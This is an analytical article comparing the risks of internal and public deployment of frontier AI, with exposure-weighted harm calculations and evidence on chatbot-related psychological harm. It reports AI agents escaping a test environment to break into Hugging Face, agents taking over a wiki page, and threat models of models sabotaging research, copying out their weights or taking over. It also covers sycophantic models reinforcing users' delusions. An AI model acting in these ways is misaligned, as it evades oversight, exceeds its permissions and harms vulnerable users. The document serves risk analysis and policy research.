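# Public and internal deployment of frontier AI: comparing risk by scale of exposure

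## Public and internal deployment, and the argument from scale

AI companies deploy their models publicly, through chatbots, apps and programming interfaces, and internally, to write code, run experiments and help build the next model. The strongest models are usually deployed internally first, and some are never released. Since about 2025, a number of AI safety researchers have argued that internal deployment carries risks as serious as those of public products, or worse. The opposing *argument from scale* is that public deployment must carry the higher stakes, because public products reach more than a billion people while a developer employs thousands. Which side is right affects how companies, regulators and outside testers should divide their limited attention, and most of their existing routines developed around public release.

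### Kinds of deployment

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Public deployment* means making a model available to customers or the general public.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, offers a common starting point for defining *internal deployment*. It applies the term to an AI system that a company makes "available for access and/or usage exclusively for the developing organization". *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) uses almost the same words, and also distinguishes internal deployment from external deployment, which serves customers or the public, and from development, in which a company has built a tool but has not yet put it to work. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it in 2023.

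In a *limited release*, which falls between internal and public deployment, a company gives access to a chosen group of outside users. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, a model able to find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Anthropic had an early version in-house from 24 February 2026 and gave the model to a small set of cybersecurity partners in April, when it did not plan a general release. Researchers disagree about whether such access is internal or external. The definition that Stix and colleagues built on counts private customers as external. But *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) records a looser one from *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, an earlier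 IAPS report by Acharya and Delaney, under which a model can still be internal when "a few external experts" have access. Treating limited release as its own category avoids the problem.

The word "exclusively" is a bigger problem, because a model that the public can use may also write its developer's training code, and on a literal reading that second use is not internal deployment. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) rejects the word for this reason. It defines internally deployed models by the "privileged tasks" they do, meaning work that shapes the developer's own research or infrastructure, and reserves "unreleased models" for those that only the developer can use. This definition suits a disclosure rule but is awkward for a comparison with public deployment, since one model would be on both sides. Delaney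 and colleagues offer a workable compromise. They count a released model as internal when the company runs it in-house in a form that outsiders cannot use, with stronger capabilities, wider access or weaker safety filters.

A model used only inside a company can also affect a large public that never interacts with it directly. Kwon and Casper list content moderation and tuning engagement algorithms among the things companies may do with internal systems. They cite Elon Musk's plan to have the Grok model go through more than 100 million posts and videos a day to decide what might interest each user.

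### Does testing count?

The most important uncertainty is whether safety testing of an unreleased model counts as internal deployment. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. If testing does not count, that breach was not an internal deployment incident.

Kwon and Casper contrast deployment with development, which suggests that a model under test is not yet deployed. But they acknowledge that development, testing and deployment are hard to separate, because a company can rely on a system for real work while still studying and refining it. A model can go from experiment to daily tool without anyone deploying it at a particular moment. Similarly, the EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development that come before a company puts a system into service, but Pistillo finds it unclear which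 activities that exemption covers.

More recent work leans towards inclusion. Delaney and colleagues describe companies as deploying their best models internally for weeks or months of "safety testing, evaluation, and iteration". Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper on placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, put it flatly: "Internal AI use includes internal testing". (The list of privileged tasks in the paper on disclosure also has "model evaluations" in it, but there the models are running the evaluations, which is a different thing from undergoing them.)

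From here on, internal deployment includes the testing of unreleased models, because a model under test shares the features that matter for the comparison: it runs on real machines, can act on them, and is unavailable to the public. Incidents and figures from tests are labeled as test results, because testers sometimes set a model to attack computer systems on purpose. An incident in a cybersecurity test shows what can go wrong in testing, but it is weak evidence of how often a model doing routine office work would behave the same way.

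### The case for internal deployment as the greater risk

Apollo Research and IAPS make much the same case. Acharya and Delaney argue that in-house models may be well ahead of the public frontier in AI research, cybersecurity and biotechnology, which also makes them a prime target for thieves. A model working on AI research may be able to reach training infrastructure, security controls, the company's code and the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), including those of its own successor. In-house models often run with fewer safeguards, since staff may work with "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request. Outsiders also see little of this, whereas users, journalists and competitors notice when a public product misbehaves. The same lack of visibility limits the evidence available to researchers, and Stix and colleagues call their own account of how internal systems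 differ from public ones speculative. Both groups also hedge on whether internal risks are greater. Delaney and colleagues write that internal risks are "distinct from, and sometimes greater than" external ones. Stix and colleagues write that the risks of highly advanced internal systems could exceed those of systems previously deployed externally, which compares future internal models with past public ones, while the argument from scale compares the two kinds of deployment at the same time.

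### The argument from scale

Set out in full, the argument has four premises.

1. Harm grows with exposure, that is, with the number of people, conversations or actions through which a model could cause harm.
2. Public deployment exposes vastly more people than internal deployment does.
3. Most realized harm, meaning harm that has already happened, comes from public use.
4. The right measure of stakes is total expected harm.

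Therefore public deployment carries the higher stakes.

The argument does not seem to have a standard defender who states all four premises together, but parts of it are embedded in law. Kwon and Casper, who studied frontier AI rules enacted or proposed in 2025, conclude that those rules inherited the assumptions of product regulation: development comes before deployment, risk arises mainly from external use, and legal duties begin when a product enters the market. They regard this as a blind spot, while a defender of the argument from scale would say the lawmakers were about right.

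The measure that the argument needs is exposure-weighted expected harm. For each kind of harm $k$, multiply the exposure $E_k$ by the probability $p_k$ that one exposure leads to harm and by the severity $s_k$ of that harm, then add up the results:

$$H = \sum_k E_k \, p_k \, s_k$$

With a single kind of harm, public deployment has the higher stakes whenever

$$\frac{E_{\text{public}}}{E_{\text{internal}}} > \frac{p_{\text{internal}}\, s_{\text{internal}}}{p_{\text{public}}\, s_{\text{public}}}$$

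Suppose, with invented figures, that a company has 500 million users and 5,000 employees, or 100,000 users per employee. Internal deployment would then carry more risk only if each exposed employee generated more than 100,000 times as much expected harm as each exposed user. The argument looks very strong in this form, which is probably why people find it persuasive.

But this result depends on measuring exposure by the number of people. One employee can set a thousand AI agents to work overnight, so counting actions instead would shrink the ratio. The calculation also holds $p$ and $s$ fixed while exposure varies, although the case for internal risk rests on both being different in internal deployment. A large exposure ratio shows that public deployment is riskier only if harm per exposure is higher internally by a smaller factor than that ratio, and counting people doesn't establish this.

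### What METR conceded

In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), Lawrence Chan of METR, which evaluates frontier models for dangerous capabilities, criticised the habit of concentrating safety checks just before public release. He also explained when a version of the argument from scale would be right. Companies test cars, children's toys and medical devices in this way, and the main danger from those products is to the consumer. Chan wrote that testing centred on release "makes sense" if AI is like those products and most of its risks come from malicious end-users or mass adoption. In a footnote, he added that such testing can prevent many harms, including the abuse of a public model for cybercrime and the mass spread of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction.

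He then argued that AI does not meet the condition, because merely possessing a powerful model or using it internally can harm people who never touch it. Thieves could steal the model, and employees could secretly misuse it. The model itself could pursue unintended goals by sabotaging research, copying its weights out of the company or recruiting human supporters, and some of this could happen during training. Chan saw theft as the least reversible of these risks. A company can withdraw a public model or stop its staff from using one, but once the weights exist, somebody can steal them.

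One objection to the first premise, that harm grows with exposure, is that the people harmed may not be the people exposed. Counting customers is a fair way to estimate the damage from a faulty toy, because the people exposed to it are the people harmed. But a stolen model could harm anyone, so the number of employees with a login can't be used to estimate the number of victims.

Theft is the weakest of Chan's examples for comparing the two kinds of deployment, because thieves can also target public models. Delaney and colleagues judge that stealing an internally deployed model is probably no easier than stealing the weights of a public one, and possibly harder, so they largely leave outside hackers out of their analysis. But if the internal model is much stronger, stealing it does more damage, even if the theft is equally difficult.

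Chan's concession is also narrower than it may look. It concerns where to put testing and depends on where most of the *risk* lies, so a defender of the argument from scale cannot satisfy it by pointing to harm so far. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold the best-known view that would make his condition plausible. According to a Berkman Klein Center summary (2025), they treat AI as a "normal" technology, akin to electricity, and challenge the idea that it threatens human existence. Their view is about AI in general, however, and does not rank public deployment as riskier than internal deployment.

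### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"Public deployment is more dangerous" can mean that public use has caused more harm so far (realized harm), that it will cause more harm on average, weighting each possible outcome by its probability (expected harm), or that the very worst outcomes are more likely to start with a public model (the worst case). Each of these claims can be true while the others are false.

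A hypothetical example shows how far recorded deaths can differ from expected deaths. Suppose public use of AI causes exactly 1,000 deaths every year, and internal deployment has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an accident that kills ten million people. Internal deployment then has an expected toll of 10,000 deaths a year, ten times that of public use. Yet after a decade there is about a 99 per cent chance that the record would show 10,000 deaths from public use and none from internal deployment, so a ranking based only on the record would wrongly treat public use as the greater risk.

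The argument from scale starts from realized harm and draws a conclusion about expected harm. This step requires assuming that past harm is a fair guide to future harm, which is reasonable for injuries that happen every week but much less so for events that have never happened.

Measuring risk by expected harm does not by itself favour public deployment either, because a rare catastrophe still counts at its probability times its severity. Many people who worry most about internal deployment could accept the fourth premise without changing their minds. Their argument tends to rest on the worst case. Stix and colleagues limit their report to two scenarios, in which a company loses control of an AI system that is automating its research, or a small group uses such a system to accumulate power undetected. Someone could think both scenarios are real possibilities and still agree that chatbots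 have done more damage to date. Public deployment also has severe worst cases, as Chan acknowledges in a footnote on weapons knowledge.

### Has anyone compared the two directly?

Nobody appears to have published a side-by-side estimate of the probability and severity of harm from public and internal deployment. The closest is a qualitative comparison in *Beware delaying public deployment* (July 2026), an AI Futures Notes post from the group that wrote the "AI 2027" scenario. It tentatively concludes that companies should not withhold their best models from the public while using them in-house, unless they also slow development and internal deployment. It judges delay probably good for preventing misuse in the near term, unclear in the medium term and likely bad in the long term. The post supports the argument from scale in one respect, saying that an AI would need more capability to seize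 power directly from inside a company than after a typical public release. But it also argues that the internal stage fixes the goals of the later public model and is therefore the better place to intervene. One reader replied, also without giving numbers, that the risk of a takeover by internally deployed models seemed "much greater".

IAPS has proposed something closer to a measurement. Delaney and colleagues want each company that uses a substantially riskier model internally to argue that doing so adds no meaningfully greater risk than publicly available AI systems and other tools already pose. Companies that did this would compare internal and public models on, for example, how much they help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The comparisons would cover the added risk from one model at a time, without multiplying it by the number of people or actions involved.

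## How to count exposure

Testing the premises that harm grows with exposure and that public deployment exposes far more people requires calculating exposure-weighted expected harm separately for public and internal deployment. This is the sum, over all kinds of harm, of exposure $E$ times probability $p$ times severity $s$.

Exposure has to cover a fixed period, such as a year. The probability $p$ should cover only attributable harm, meaning harm that would not have happened without the model, because some people would have found the same bad advice through a search engine. The probability also depends on the safeguards around the model, so the same model can have a low $p$ behind a chatbot's filters and a higher one on a research cluster where staff work without them. Severity is hard to average because harms as different as a stolen database and a death have to be expressed in a common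 measure, such as money or years of life, and people will disagree about how to convert them.

Because $p$ is a probability per unit of exposure, its unit has to match the unit of $E$. A risk of one in a million per user is very different from a risk of one in a million per conversation if the user has 500 conversations a year.

### Many people at low risk

The best support for the argument from scale comes from epidemiology. In *Sick individuals and sick populations*, Geoffrey Rose (1985) pointed out that a large group at low risk can produce more cases of a disease than a small group at high risk. His example was Down's syndrome, which is much more likely when the mother is older. Mothers under 30 were individually at minimal risk, but they had half of the babies with the condition because they were so numerous. Mothers aged 40 and over had only 13 per cent. Rose concluded that relative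 risk, which compares the risk of exposed people with that of unexposed people, may be the best guide to how strongly a cause acts but does not measure its importance for public health.

The same arithmetic works for AI. Suppose that a billion users each have a one-in-a-million chance per year of coming to serious harm through a public model, and that 10,000 employees each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of setting off an equally serious harm with an internal one. The expected numbers of cases, public and then internal, are

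$$10^9 \times 10^{-6} = 1{,}000 \qquad\qquad 10^4 \times 10^{-3} = 10$$

Each employee is 1,000 times as risky as each user, but public deployment still produces 100 times as many cases. Internal deployment would cause as much total harm only if its cases were 100 times as severe on average, or if the risk per employee rose from one in a thousand to one in ten.

The parallel is imperfect in two ways. Rose could count cases without considering severity because they were all the same condition, but the dispute about internal deployment is largely about severity. Each of his cases also belonged to a pregnancy in the group he was counting, whereas the employee in the calculation above sets off a harm that may fall on someone else.

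Rose thought doctors should still pay attention to small groups at high risk. He wrote that protecting high-risk individuals does not usually compete with lowering the risk of a whole population, although he gave priority to the causes of the overall rate. He also saw an advantage in the high-risk approach because it uses limited resources where the need is greatest.

His paper describes a problem that also affects measuring $p$ for public models. He observed that if everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, studies comparing patients with healthy people would lead researchers to call lung cancer a genetic disease, because there would be no non-smokers to compare. Chatbots are not yet that widespread worldwide, but among university students or programmers it may already be hard to find a comparison group that doesn't use them.

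### What companies have disclosed

Public exposure is fairly easy to count. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in early November 2026, up 200 million in two months, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), which summarises figures from Adam Fry, who leads the consumer product. That fits with OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), which put the number at more than 1 billion at the end of August. The billion active users OpenAI first announced in July also included users of its coding agent Codex and its workplace product, CTV News reported. More than two million businesses also use OpenAI's models, and those that build a model into their own services can expose people who don't know they are using it. Other developers' users would add to the total, with a lot of overlap.

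Figures for internal exposure are much patchier. Mentat's *The first frontier lab files* put Anthropic's staff at roughly 5,000 in June 2026, but that figure is unofficial, and not all of those people would have access to the strongest models.

OpenAI has given the most detail on how its staff use agents, meaning AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, or 24.8 hours of agent runtime per person per eight-hour day. Until June, total agent runtime had been lower than total human working time. The median researcher was using more than $600 of inference (the computing needed to run a trained model) a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. An outside customer would pay about $1.75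 million for the 90th-percentile researcher's usage over a working year of 250 days.

Use is similarly skewed across the whole company. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reported that by June the heaviest 1 per cent of the company's daily Codex users regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work a day, the equivalent of two and a half agents working around the clock. Codex produced 99.8 per cent of the tokens (chunks of text) that OpenAI's models generated for its staff.

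These metrics measure runtime, and an agent can run for hours without achieving much. OpenAI found that a human had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. It also noted that its metrics cover most but not all use, and that it counts managers and infrastructure builders as researchers.

A bigger obstacle is that nearly all the internal figures are ratios and percentiles. OpenAI published them without the number of researchers behind them, the number of agents running at any time, or the share of the company's computing that goes to its own staff, so an outsider can't turn 3.1 agent-workdays into an exposure figure for the formula. Totals alone don't help much either. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026, but that sum doesn't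 show how the capacity was split between customers and Anthropic's own work.

Charnock and colleagues want developers to fill some of these gaps. Their proposed disclosures include roughly how many employees have access to internally deployed models and how senior they are, whether agents run without human steering for seconds or for days, and what proportion of internal inference goes to those models. That proportion would still not show the split between internal and customer use, because it covers only internal inference. They leave both staff access and computing out of the four disclosures they would put first. They are cautious about computing figures because these could reveal a company's research plans, and because a visible shift towards internal use could push rivals to speed up their own. They suggest giving sensitive figures confidentially to regulators or trusted outsiders rather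 than publishing them.

### People, conversations or agent-hours

Even with full disclosure, someone would have to choose what to count. The comparison below uses the billion users and 10,000 employees from the earlier example. It assumes that a public model works for each user for ten minutes a week, which is a guess, and that every employee uses agents at the rate of OpenAI's researchers, which favors the case for internal risk.

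| Unit | Public, per week | Internal, per week | Public exposure divided by internal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 1 billion | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Hours of model activity | 167 million | 1.24 million | about 134 |
| Hours with access to the developer's training systems | none, barring a break-in | up to 1.24 million | zero |

Switching units doesn't change the expected harm, as long as the probability changes along with the exposure. Someone who counts hours has to use the risk per hour, and the two still multiply to 1,000 public cases and 10 internal ones. But the unit does affect how believable the assumptions look. In the example, each employee was assumed to be 1,000 times as risky as each user, which sounded like a large concession to people who worry about internal deployment. However, each employee's agents run for 744 times as many hours as the model works for each user,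 so internal agents were assumed to be only about 1.3 times as dangerous per hour as a chatbot.

That factor looks too low for agents that might reach the training infrastructure and security controls that Acharya and Delaney worry about. If the model works for each user for an hour a week instead of ten minutes, the factor rises to about 8, but that still seems modest. Counting employees therefore understates internal exposure whenever a few of them run many agents with wide permissions, and a risk that seems high per employee can be low per action.

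Conversations are a poor unit for a similar reason. At a minimum of one conversation a week each, ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users have at least 62 billion a year, far more than any developer's staff could. But a conversation can be a question about a recipe or a job that takes an agent all night. By May 2026, 25.6 per cent of the individual Codex users whom OpenAI sampled had made at least one request that a model estimated would take a person more than eight hours.

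Counting agent-hours raises the public total as well as the internal one, because developers also sell agents to customers, who are members of the public. If ten million customers each ran agents for ten hours a week, public activity in the table would rise by 100 million hours, and the ratio of public to internal activity would go from 134 to about 215. Customers' agents can also have wide permissions, for example in a bank's payment system. The gap is much smaller when measured in agent-hours than in people, but it probably doesn't close. Reversing the ranking would require showing that an internal hour is far more dangerous than a public one, because of stronger models, more sensitive access or weaker safeguards.

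Computing power is a poor guide to danger, although companies already meter it and it covers training and experiments, which have no users. On 7 August 2026, after early evidence that its new model Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI restricted Astra to more secure research environments. OpenAI analysed some of its reinforcement learning work, which trains models by rewarding successful behaviour, and found that the chips allocated to Astra-class models there fell by 59.2 per cent in the following week. Researchers moved other models onto the spare capacity, which offset about 85 per cent of the drop. Total computing barely changed, so a measure of exposure based on total chips would have missed the cut in Astra's use.

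### People who never used the model

Every unit so far counts the people or machines using a model. These units leave out Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's test models broke into in July 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that a different group of OpenAI agents had also taken over a German wiki page, and that OpenAI had not disclosed it. A count of OpenAI's staff would leave out the wiki's owners and readers.

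For harms like these, the relevant number is how many people depend on the systems an agent can reach. Suppose one employee starts an agent that puts a security flaw into a software package with five million installations. The internal headcount is one, but the flaw exposes five million computers. If $E$ counts employees, the damage to everyone downstream belongs in $s$, as a very high severity per incident. If $E$ counts the people downstream, $p$ has to be each person's chance of harm, including the chance that the incident happens at all. Putting the five million in both $E$ and $s$ would count the same victims twice.

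Public models also expose outsiders, since someone who never uses ChatGPT can lose money to someone who does. User numbers therefore understate public exposure as well. The number of third parties at risk is probably the most important measure for severe harms, but nobody seems to have a good estimate of it for either kind of deployment.

### When harm does not grow in step with exposure

With $p$ and $s$ fixed, the formula implies that doubling exposure doubles harm. That is a good approximation for rare mistakes or abuses that happen independently, and the argument from scale is strongest for these harms. ChatGPT users make 1.5 billion images a week, according to ClawBeat. If one in a million were a forged document that got past somebody's checks, there would be 1,500 such forgeries a week, and 3,000 if the number of images doubled.

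Other harms have a threshold. Suppose a team can carefully check the work of up to 20 agents. With 20 or fewer, the agents' mistakes do little damage because the team catches them. With 40, half of the work goes unchecked, so the harm rises from almost nothing to something substantial while exposure only doubles. In OpenAI's research organisation, agent runtime rose from less than human working time to 3.1 times human working time in under three months. Whether that crossed a threshold depends on how much checking people still do. Charnock and colleagues include a relevant measure among their four priorities, the proportion of changes to a developer's training pipeline that a human expert reviews.

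A harm that can happen only once levels off instead. An example is the first publication of a method for getting around a model's safety filters, after which anyone can copy it. If each of $n$ people independently has a probability $p$ of finding and publishing the method, the chance that at least one of them does so is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is one in a million, the chance of at least one event is 63 per cent with a million users and 99.995 per cent with ten million. Going from ten million users to a billion multiplies exposure by 100 but barely raises that chance. A probability cannot exceed 100 per cent, so if a one-off disaster has a 1 per cent chance of starting inside a company, public deployment can be at most 100 times as likely to start it, however many users there are.

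Harm can also fall almost entirely on a few people. Psychological distress linked to chatbots may work this way, since only a small share of users show signs of it. If all the harm falls on one especially vulnerable group, adding 100 million users from outside that group lowers the average risk per user without changing the number of people harmed. In that case, a company could estimate harm better from the size of the vulnerable group and the time its members spend with the model than from its total user count.

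Use inside companies is also concentrated. In a research organisation of 1,000 people with OpenAI's usage figures, the top 100 users would use at least $700,000 of inference a day in total, and the bottom 500 at most about $300,000. If risk follows usage, a company could watch a large part of its internal exposure by closely monitoring 100 people. Rose's high-risk approach works best in this kind of situation.

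## Psychological harm among public users

The argument from scale has more evidence for psychological harm than for any other risk. Only a very small share of chatbot users seem to be in serious trouble at any time, but among a billion users that is still many people.

The most quoted figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated how many users show signs of three kinds of distress in a given week. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users then and has 1.2 billion now.

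| Sign in a user's messages | Share of weekly users | People at 800 million users | People at 1.2 billion users, if the share is unchanged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

The last column is only a projection, because OpenAI does not seem to have published newer shares. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a test of how well models respond in mental health conversations, not of how many users are in distress.

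### How OpenAI counted

OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each kind of distress looks like in a conversation, asked outside clinicians to review them, and used the guides to flag real conversations. The figures count people whose messages look like those of someone in distress, because nobody examined the users.

When a condition is rare, false alarms can make up a large share of the users a detection system flags. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases. If its system wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000 for psychosis or mania, it would produce about 400,000 false alarms among 800 million users, leaving only about 160,000 real cases among the 560,000 users flagged. OpenAI gave no error rate with its estimates, so outsiders can't calculate the actual number of false alarms.

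The shares also miss some people, because some hide their distress from a chatbot and the 0.15 per cent for suicide covers only explicit signs. The three rows can't be added together, since one person can show several kinds of distress. If the shares are right, between 1.2 million and 2.96 million people were flagged in a week.

Steven Adler, who formerly led safety projects at OpenAI, has pointed out that AI companies tend to publish information that makes them appear to have the problem under control. *About Chatbot Psychosis* (Raicu, 2025) places his warning next to the subtitle of OpenAI's post, which advertises a 65 to 80 per cent reduction in responses that fall short of the company's standards. However, OpenAI also chose to release prevalence figures that are hardly flattering.

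### From distress to attributable harm

A person who tells ChatGPT about suicidal plans may have had them for months. To estimate attributable harm, one needs to know how the same people would have fared without chatbots. For a given outcome, let $r_1$ be the yearly rate among $N$ users and $r_0$ the rate those same users would have had with no chatbot. Then

$$A = N\,(r_1 - r_0)$$

Nobody can observe $r_0$ directly, and OpenAI's estimates provide no information about it. $A$ can be negative if chatbots prevent more cases than they cause. A value of zero could mean that chatbots have no effect, or that they cause 5,000 cases and prevent 5,000 others.

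A chatbot that worsens an illness also does harm, and such cases are harder to count than those in which it causes the illness. The case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient whose chatbot had backed up their delusions. The treating clinicians did not consider the chatbot the primary cause of the psychosis, but they saw it as one of several factors in the patient's behavior and deterioration.

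Rates in the general population give a rough idea of $r_0$. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that about one person in 300 has schizophrenia. If that rate held among ChatGPT's 800 million users, about 2.7 million would have the illness, nearly five times as many as OpenAI flagged for psychosis or mania. In the US government's 2023 National Survey on Drug Use and Health, 1.4 per cent of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year. At that rate, about 11 million of 800 million people would have made one, compared with the 1.2 million OpenAI flagged in a week.

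These comparisons are loose, because ChatGPT's users are not typical of the general population and the figures cover different periods. But they show that OpenAI would expect to see distress on roughly this scale even if ChatGPT had no effect on users' mental health. The figures of 560,000 and 1.2 million users are therefore weak evidence that ChatGPT does harm, although some of those users may well be worse off because of it.

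The same problem affects individual cases. According to *First Presentation With Psychotic Symptoms in a Population-Based Sample* (2017), which used records from five large health systems, about 86 in 100,000 people aged 15 to 29 have a first psychotic episode each year. Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis* cites data from the research organisation RAND that 22 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 21 use generative AI for mental health advice, and notes that psychosis most often begins at those ages. About 17 million Americans are in that age group, so about 3.7 million use AI this way. Around 3,200 of them would have a first psychotic episode each year even if AI had no effect. The true number is probably higher, since people who seek mental health advice are more likely than average to be unwell.

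### People whom chatbots may have helped

*Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* cites surveys in which roughly 25 to 50 per cent of respondents used chatbots for mental health, though some of those surveys covered only people who already used chatbots. With that many users, even a modest benefit could prevent a lot of harm. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI* reports preliminary evidence that Woebot and Wysa, chatbots built for mental health support, may ease depression and anxiety.

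The most striking claim of benefit comes from *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion chatbot Replika. Thirty of them (3 per cent) said that Replika had stopped them from thinking about suicide. These students chose to use Replika and reported the effect themselves, and there was no comparison group. Their reports are therefore about as weak as evidence as those of users who blame a chatbot for a breakdown, and it would be inconsistent to count one kind and ignore the other.

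### Randomised trials

Randomized trials of chatbot use can separate the effects of chatbots from differences between people who use them and people who don't. The most relevant is *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), who recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and paid them to give up AI assistants, 306 for two weeks and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked more than 30 AI services and checked whether participants sent ChatGPT messages from other devices.

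Two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations compared with the one-day group. That would move an average person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. The two-week group also saw more people in person and felt more socially supported. Two weeks after the trial ended, their loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations lower than the other group's. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and some said that without it they had asked friends or colleagues for help.

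This result warrants caution. Zhao and colleagues designed the trial to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, three times what they found, and their figures imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.19. Participants knew which group they were in. About a quarter of the one-day group dropped out by the end, against 14 per cent of the two-week group, which could bias the comparison if the people who left were unusually lonely or content. The researchers found no effect on mood or broader wellbeing.

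Even so, a small average effect can matter with this many users. Suppose loneliness follows a bell curve, regular use shifts everyone by 0.10 standard deviations, and anyone two standard deviations above the old average counts as severely lonely. The severely lonely share then rises from 2.3 to 2.9 per cent, or about 600,000 extra people for every 100 million regular users. But this estimate depends heavily on the assumption that everyone shifts equally, and two weeks is a short time.

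Other trials point in different directions:

- Fang and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people through four weeks of daily chatbot use. As *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) summarises the results, heavier users ended up lonelier, socialised less and depended more on the chatbot emotionally. But participants decided for themselves how much to use it, and lonely people may simply talk to chatbots more. The trial also had no group that avoided chatbots, as *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) points out.
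- A 21-day trial with 183 participants compared daily chats with an AI companion to daily word games. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), it found no overall effect on loneliness or relationships.
- *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a trial of Flourish, an app designed to improve students' wellbeing. Loneliness fell in both groups over the semester, but it fell faster among students who had the app.

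These results are compatible. A simple comparison would need about 1,600 people per group to reliably detect an effect of 0.10 standard deviations, so a trial with 183 participants could easily have missed one that small. The products also differ. An app designed to connect students with each other may reduce loneliness, while a general assistant may slightly increase it because people ask it for small bits of help instead of asking each other.

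None of these trials was large enough to study severe harm. At the rate for people aged 15 to 29, about 0.02 first psychotic episodes would be expected among the 625 participants in the trial by Zhao and colleagues in two weeks. Much of the remaining research provides weaker evidence about causation. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* covers 119 articles, including conceptual papers, tests with invented patients, and studies that found correlations between problematic chatbot use and mental health symptoms.

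### Psychiatric records

Psychiatric records can capture the severe cases that trials miss. For *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee searched their notes from December 2022 to April 2026 for AI-related words (also covered in Psychiatric News, *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode*, 2026). Of 215,712 people who received mental health care, three raters judged that 28 (0.013 per cent) had AI psychosis, meaning psychosis linked to chatbot use.

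The raters thought chatbots had worsened existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 cases. In six more, the chatbot was the subject of the delusions. That leaves at most four patients in whom a chatbot might have set off new symptoms. However, 17 of the 28 patients were in their first psychotic episode. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, argues that people in the early stages of psychosis are especially vulnerable because they are looking for an explanation of what is happening to them.

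For comparison, the study also reports 28 other patients who had delusions about AI but no record of having used a chatbot. Delusions incorporate whatever is in the news, so a patient who believes that ChatGPT is sending coded messages was not necessarily harmed by talking to it. Another 17 patients with psychosis had used chatbots with no apparent effect on their illness.

Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for sycophancy (flattering users and agreeing with them too readily). The researchers see this timing as a sign that the model contributed. But ChatGPT's user base was also growing quickly, and clinicians were increasingly likely to ask about chatbots, so cases would probably have risen anyway.

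In a similar search, described in Aarhus University's *New research*, a Danish team led by the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard screened the records of 53,974 patients and found 126 whose notes mentioned chatbots. The team judged that chatbot use seemed to have harmed 38 of them (0.07 per cent of all patients). This rate is five times Vanderbilt's, mostly because the team also counted suicidal thoughts, eating disorders and other problems. According to Petrova's *AI and mental health* (2026), 11 of the 38 had worsened delusions, or 0.02 per cent of all patients, which is close to the Vanderbilt rate.

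Østergaard stresses that his study does not prove cause, but he calls the recorded cases the tip of the iceberg because clinicians often don't ask about chatbots or write down the answer. He is probably right that many cases go unrecorded. But some of the recorded patients might have deteriorated just as much without a chatbot, so the true number of patients harmed could be higher or lower than 38.

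About 59 million American adults received mental health treatment in 2023, according to the national survey. If 0.013 to 0.07 per cent of them had records like these, that would be about 8,000 to 42,000 people over roughly three years. This estimate extrapolates from one American hospital system and one Danish region to a whole country, so it is useful only as an order of magnitude.

Chatbots could plausibly harm users by reinforcing delusions or mania. Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026) reports that every version of ChatGPT researchers tested gave inappropriate or only partly appropriate answers to psychotic messages at a rate the researchers considered unacceptable. Transluce, a research organisation that tests AI models, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 77 model variants and invented users in crisis. Its *Announcing Transluce's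 Mental Health Evaluation* (2026) reports that the newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2 to 36 per cent of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69 to 82 per cent for GPT-4o and models of similar age.

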